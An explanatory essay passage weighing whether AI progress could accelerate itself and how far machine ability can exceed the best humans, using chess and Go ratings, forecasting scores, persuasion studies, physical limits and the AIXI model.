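*The Singularity* bases the proportionality thesis on a single historical example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a condition that AI companies could check with their own data. The condition is that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

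Suppose a new model is one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and using it raises a company's research effort by *x* per cent. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that *x* per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms *x* per cent more efficient. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. To keep the acceleration going, the better algorithms must add at least one more point:

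0.065 × *x* ≥ 1, so *x* must be at least about 15

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15 per cent more productive. (On the same figures, a full tenfold step adds 15 points, about the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8.)

To estimate the real value of *x*, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff said AI made them about four times as productive. They assumed AI gave no clear benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points below Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points means multiplying productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, for each point, which is a gain of about 9 per cent. This is below 15 per cent, so they conclude AI progress isn't yet accelerating by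 itself.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions, as we can see by changing one at a time:

| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | 9% | 15% | No |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% | No |
| Staff make up only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | No |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% | Yes |
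| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% | Yes |

None of these alternatives is far-fetched. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. But they also expect the benefit per point to be rising, and one of the studies they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year.

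Other evidence suggests that AI is contributing more to research, but doesn't show how much faster research has become. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the GitHub study showed that extra code can add little to finished products. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used by AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months, but that doesn't show how much the tools helped.

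The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing to train the final versions of its models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. Progress may also come in spurts. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other.

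So far the evidence is closer to Thorstad's view than to Chalmers's, but it doesn't show the decline in returns that Thorstad expects. He could reply that returns often rise in a field's early years before they fall.

Even if AI begins to accelerate its own progress, this may not help an AI that is average at everything. Like an average adult, such an AI couldn't do AI research, so its progress would depend on human researchers and the growth rates in the tables above. The speed-up matters more for an AI that is already excellent at AI research but average at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think such an AI might at first improve faster only in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while its judgment and ability to learn in new situations lag behind. But if better algorithms improved its weak abilities as much as its strong ones, then at Redwood's guess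 of six tenfold steps in a year, the weak abilities would go from average to the best human level in ten or eleven months.

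## How much room is there above the best human?

The room above the best human ranges from none in noughts and crosses to a factor of billions in the speed of arithmetic. The argument's third premise, that the scale runs far beyond the best human, is therefore true of some tasks and false of others. We have good reasons to expect a lot of room in open-ended work such as science, but nobody knows how to measure it.

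### Perfect play and superhuman play

Yudkowsky calls a machine's play "optimal" if no possible player could do better. He calls it "strongly superhuman" if the machine performs orders of magnitude better than people, or if it wins in ways that shock them because they never understood the principles behind its moves.

A machine can be optimal without being superhuman. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly with a little practice, and then no machine can beat them. Draughts is much harder, but programs have played it perfectly since 2007. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even these programs can't beat a person who makes no mistakes.

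Arithmetic is a simple task, but it leaves a great deal of room above human performance. A person might take ten seconds to add two six-digit numbers. In that time, one core of an ordinary 3 GHz processor can do about 30 billion additions.

A machine can be strongly superhuman and still have weak spots that a human expert would notice. Yudkowsky therefore puts machines that human advice can no longer improve in a separate category, "efficient". In his rough timeline, chess engines were always beating people by 2006 but became efficient only around 2016.

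### Chess

Suppose a casual chess player is rated 1,000 and Magnus Carlsen is rated 2,850, a gap of 1,850 Elo points. Carlsen's actual rating was 2,840 in May 2026 (*Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700*, 2026) and 2,804 in December (Sportal.bg, *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, 2026).

The engine Stockfish is far above the best human chess player, but its rating depends on who tests it. On the list Schüle (2026) published in *CEGT* in February, Stockfish 18 had 3,612 points when running on one processor. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists two higher ratings for the same version, both in chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026), an engine tester's website, sets Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and rates other engines relative to it.

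| Source and type of list | Stockfish's rating | Points above Carlsen | Share of the gap between casual player and Carlsen | Carlsen's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schüle, one processor | 3,612 | 762 | 41% | 1.2 |
| Banks, Chess324 | 3,829 | 979 | 53% | 0.4 |
| Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, own scale | 3,905 | 1,055 | 57% | 0.2 |
| Banks, Fischer random chess | 4,093 | 1,243 | 67% | 0.1 |

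The last column comes from the Elo formula. Against an engine 762 points ahead, Carlsen's expected score is about 0.012 per game, so in 100 games he could expect to draw two or three and lose the rest.

About twenty years after engines overtook the best humans, the best engine on each of the four lists is still closer to Carlsen than Carlsen is to the casual player, which is very different from Yudkowsky's drawing.

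The comparison is only approximate because Elo ratings predict results within a group of players who meet each other, and people and engines mostly play opponents of their own kind. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess therefore calls its numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, and warns that engines have had no realistic human ratings since they became superhuman. To put both groups on the same scale properly, top players would have to play hundreds of games against current engines.

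Draws also make the measured gap between players smaller. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* gives the results of 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. It therefore scored 64 per cent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. If only the games with a winner counted, it would have scored 87 per cent, and its lead would be about 330.

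Most experts believe that perfect chess, like perfect draughts, ends in a draw. If they are right, engines will draw more often as they approach perfection, and the rating gaps between them will shrink even if their play keeps improving. This ceiling on results might also keep Stockfish's lead over Carlsen modest even if Stockfish plays much better.

Whether Stockfish counts as superintelligent at chess depends on which players we compare Carlsen with. AI Futures' definition requires an engine to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. If the median professional is rated 2,500, the usual requirement for a grandmaster, Carlsen leads by 350 points and an engine needs a rating of 3,550. Stockfish meets that threshold on every rating list. If we instead measure Carlsen's lead over a casual player rated 1,000, an engine needs 6,550. No engine is close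 to that rating, and it may be impossible to reach.

### Go

Go players measure differences in skill with handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Yudkowsky quotes a remark that top players used to think they were one or two stones below God, but changed their estimate to three or four after playing AlphaGo.

Even experts had thus underestimated the room above them by about half. But three or four stones is still small compared with the human range, since amateur ranks are roughly one stone apart and a complete beginner is about 30 ranks below a strong amateur. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a stone matters more between strong players than between weak ones. The players' estimate is also a guess about perfect play, which nobody has seen.

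### Forecasting and the limits of prediction

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and a program can practise them by playing against itself, but most human work isn't like that. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala asks how far AI could exceed human experts in general. He divides expertise into pattern recognition (noticing the cues that matter) and mental simulation (imagining how a situation might develop).

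People's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, according to research by the psychologist Gary Klein that Sotala cites. One of Klein's experts predicted how Poland's change from socialism to a market economy would go using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He did fairly well, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close failing factories. Computer models can already include thousands of variables, although combining many different kinds of knowledge in one model would be harder.

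The best evidence on human forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. The most accurate participants, known as superforecasters, did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. The organisers used the Brier score, which punishes confident mistakes. For a yes-or-no question, it is

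Brier score = 2(1 − *p*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. The last column below shows what probability someone would have to give the right answer every time to get each score.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
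| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |
| Perfect forecaster | 0 | 100% |

By the second year, even a perfect forecaster could have beaten the superforecasters by only 0.07, less than their lead of 0.12 over the other participants in the first year. On this measure, there was little room left above the best humans. But superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. If we measure skill by how far ahead someone can forecast accurately, an AI could have much more room.

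How far AI could surpass the best human at prediction depends on how quickly uncertainty grows. Critics of superintelligence, including the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, argue that small errors in what we know about the world multiply over time, until no amount of computing power helps. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 100 times its original size, which takes about 13 days. Measurements ten times as precise would extend the useful forecast by less than seven days, and another tenfold improvement would add the same. A forecaster far more able than any human might then predict the weather only a few weeks further ahead.

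Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. How predictable something is also depends on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed good theories, and statistical programs can judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly better than their friends.

Some events are probably impossible for any mind to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent fifteen years studying long-term political forecasts and found that experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, but nobody could have said how. Sotala replies that an AI could still predict the consequences of a surprising event once it had happened and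 react to changes faster than people, just as a chess player can win without planning the whole game at the first move.

Sotala also looks for signs that extra intelligence stops being useful near the top of the human range. He cites a long study of American children drawn from the most able 1 per cent, which compared the top and bottom quarters of the group. As adults, 32 per cent of the top quarter had doctorates and 3 per cent had tenure at a leading university, compared with 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent of the bottom quarter. Extra ability therefore seems to remain useful even among the most able people, though family background and ambition may explain part of the difference. The study can't show whether this continues above the human range.

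He concludes that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks, which goes further than his evidence. He found no proof that the process must take longer, but that isn't a reason to expect it to be so quick.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is an open-ended task on which AI already seems to have passed skilled humans. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

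This doesn't mean the AI understands people three times as well, since a slightly better argument might persuade many hesitant people to donate. Canvassers also aren't necessarily the most persuasive people alive. Persuasion has a ceiling, because some listeners won't change their minds whatever anyone tells them, and nobody can donate more than they have.

### What machines can do that brains can't

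Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also expect AI to be able to exceed human ability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they see no "fundamental blockers" that would stop AI developed with current methods at the human level. They give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has a better intuitive grasp of proteins than any person because it works with them directly, while people never evolved to perceive them.

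This is an assumption for planning safety work, and failing to see an obstacle doesn't prove that none exists. Shah and colleagues also assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce large sudden jumps in general ability. They expect that there is room above the best human, but they don't expect a modest increase in resources to take AI far into that range suddenly. They do think progress could become very fast if AI automates research.

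Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that machines have over brains, all of which grow with more computing power:

- They can read and write much faster. Current language models take in several books within seconds.
- They can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- They can hold more in working memory and memorise more.
- They can move to a better computer, even while running.
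- Developers can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, without having to explain it in words.

A machine that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in about a week. If a thousand copies each study a different subject and then combine what they learned, every copy can know all thousand subjects. No human team can do this, because each member has to learn everything separately.

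These advantages make it hard to believe that AI would stop exactly at the level of the best human, but some of them add speed or numbers without adding insight. A million average chess players can't beat Carlsen by thinking for longer if none of them sees the winning move. Extra memory may also help less directly than it seems to. Sotala points out that people's working memory may depend on how well they ignore irrelevant information, in which case adding memory chips to a simulated human brain wouldn't be enough to expand its working memory.

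Brains may even have some advantages over machines. Genewein and colleagues mention that analogue computation could use less energy than digital. They also report Lawrence's argument that people form deep concepts because they can communicate only slowly. Someone who can pass on only a few words a second has to work out what matters, which a machine that can transmit everything may never need to do.

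### Physical and logical limits

The physical limits on thinking machines are far beyond what the human brain achieves. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while signals in a machine can approach the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast.

Energy sets another limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits a second at that minimum. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Even if each operation involved erasing a thousand bits, a perfectly efficient machine could do almost 7,000 times as many operations with the same power. A large data centre can use more than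 a million times as much power as a brain.

Other limits matter much sooner. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things, economies and the weather happen in real time unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them. If doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after five years, a superintelligence may have to wait five years for the answer. Building things also takes time and materials.

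Some problems are too large to solve by checking every possibility. A delivery driver with 30 towns to visit has about 4 × 10^30 possible round trips. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 140,000 years. In practice, approximate methods quickly find routes nearly as short as the best one, so failing to find the best one would add little distance.

As Genewein and colleagues admit, we can't tell from any of these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. The limits rule out a machine that knows everything or can do anything, but they still allow an enormous range of machines.

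### The most intelligent possible agent

There is also a mathematical limit on intelligence itself. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the DeepMind report's co-authors, earlier proposed measuring an agent by its average performance on all tasks that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is a task, including the world in which the agent performs it. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn on that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task. Σ means that we add up the results for every task. Each extra bit of length halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count for much more than complicated ones.

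Here is a version with only three tasks and invented scores:

| Task | Length | Weight | Average adult | Genius | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Complicated | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.2751** | **0.2759** | **0.3135** |

The genius is nine times as good as the average adult at the complicated task, but the genius's total is only 0.3 per cent higher. That total is 48 times as far from the maximum as it is from the average adult's, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. But almost all of the distance to the maximum comes from a few remaining mistakes on the two easier tasks. If the weights favoured complicated tasks, the human range would look wide, with little room above it.

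The measure has a true zero, so percentages of it make sense, but it doesn't avoid the problem of choosing weights. The length of a task's description depends on the programming language, so different languages give different weights. Critics also object that we care about performance in our own world, not in every world a computer could simulate. Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers could restrict the measure to tasks of human interest, but then somebody has to choose those tasks. They use the measure to support the idea that intelligence has a continuous scale, but don't score any person or AI system.

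Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works in three steps:

1. It considers every computable explanation of the world it is in, and treats simpler explanations as more likely at first.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the explanations that predicted it and lowers the others.
3. It chooses the action that leads to the greatest expected reward over the long run, taking all the remaining explanations into account.

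AIXI explores when it expects to learn something useful, and stops once it knows enough. It won't do best at every task, because a program designed for chess, for example, doesn't have to discover the rules first. But no agent has a higher average score over all tasks with these weights.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to work out what every possible program does, including programs that run forever, and no general method can identify those programs. Developers can only build approximations, which improve with more computing power.

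### Does a distant limit make progress easier?

A very high limit means that AI could go far beyond the best human, but we can't infer from it how much work each step would take. The speed of light is about 25 million times a champion sprinter's top speed, but that doesn't mean a little more training would make the sprinter twice as fast.

Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI, the most direct way to approach the limit, need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Suppose a machine tests every explanation up to a certain length. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of explanations, so ten more bits require about a thousand times as much computing. If computing power grows tenfold a year, that takes three years, and adding 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, would take thirty.

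Developers have done much better than brute force by finding methods that ignore most of the possibilities. Genewein and colleagues note that even chess programs needed such methods, because brute-force search fails in almost every realistic task. They also see some theoretical support for the idea that today's language models crudely approximate AIXI's prediction method and could keep improving well beyond the human level. But they call these arguments incomplete, and developers can't predict from AIXI's existence how soon they'll find the next shortcut or how much it will improve their systems.
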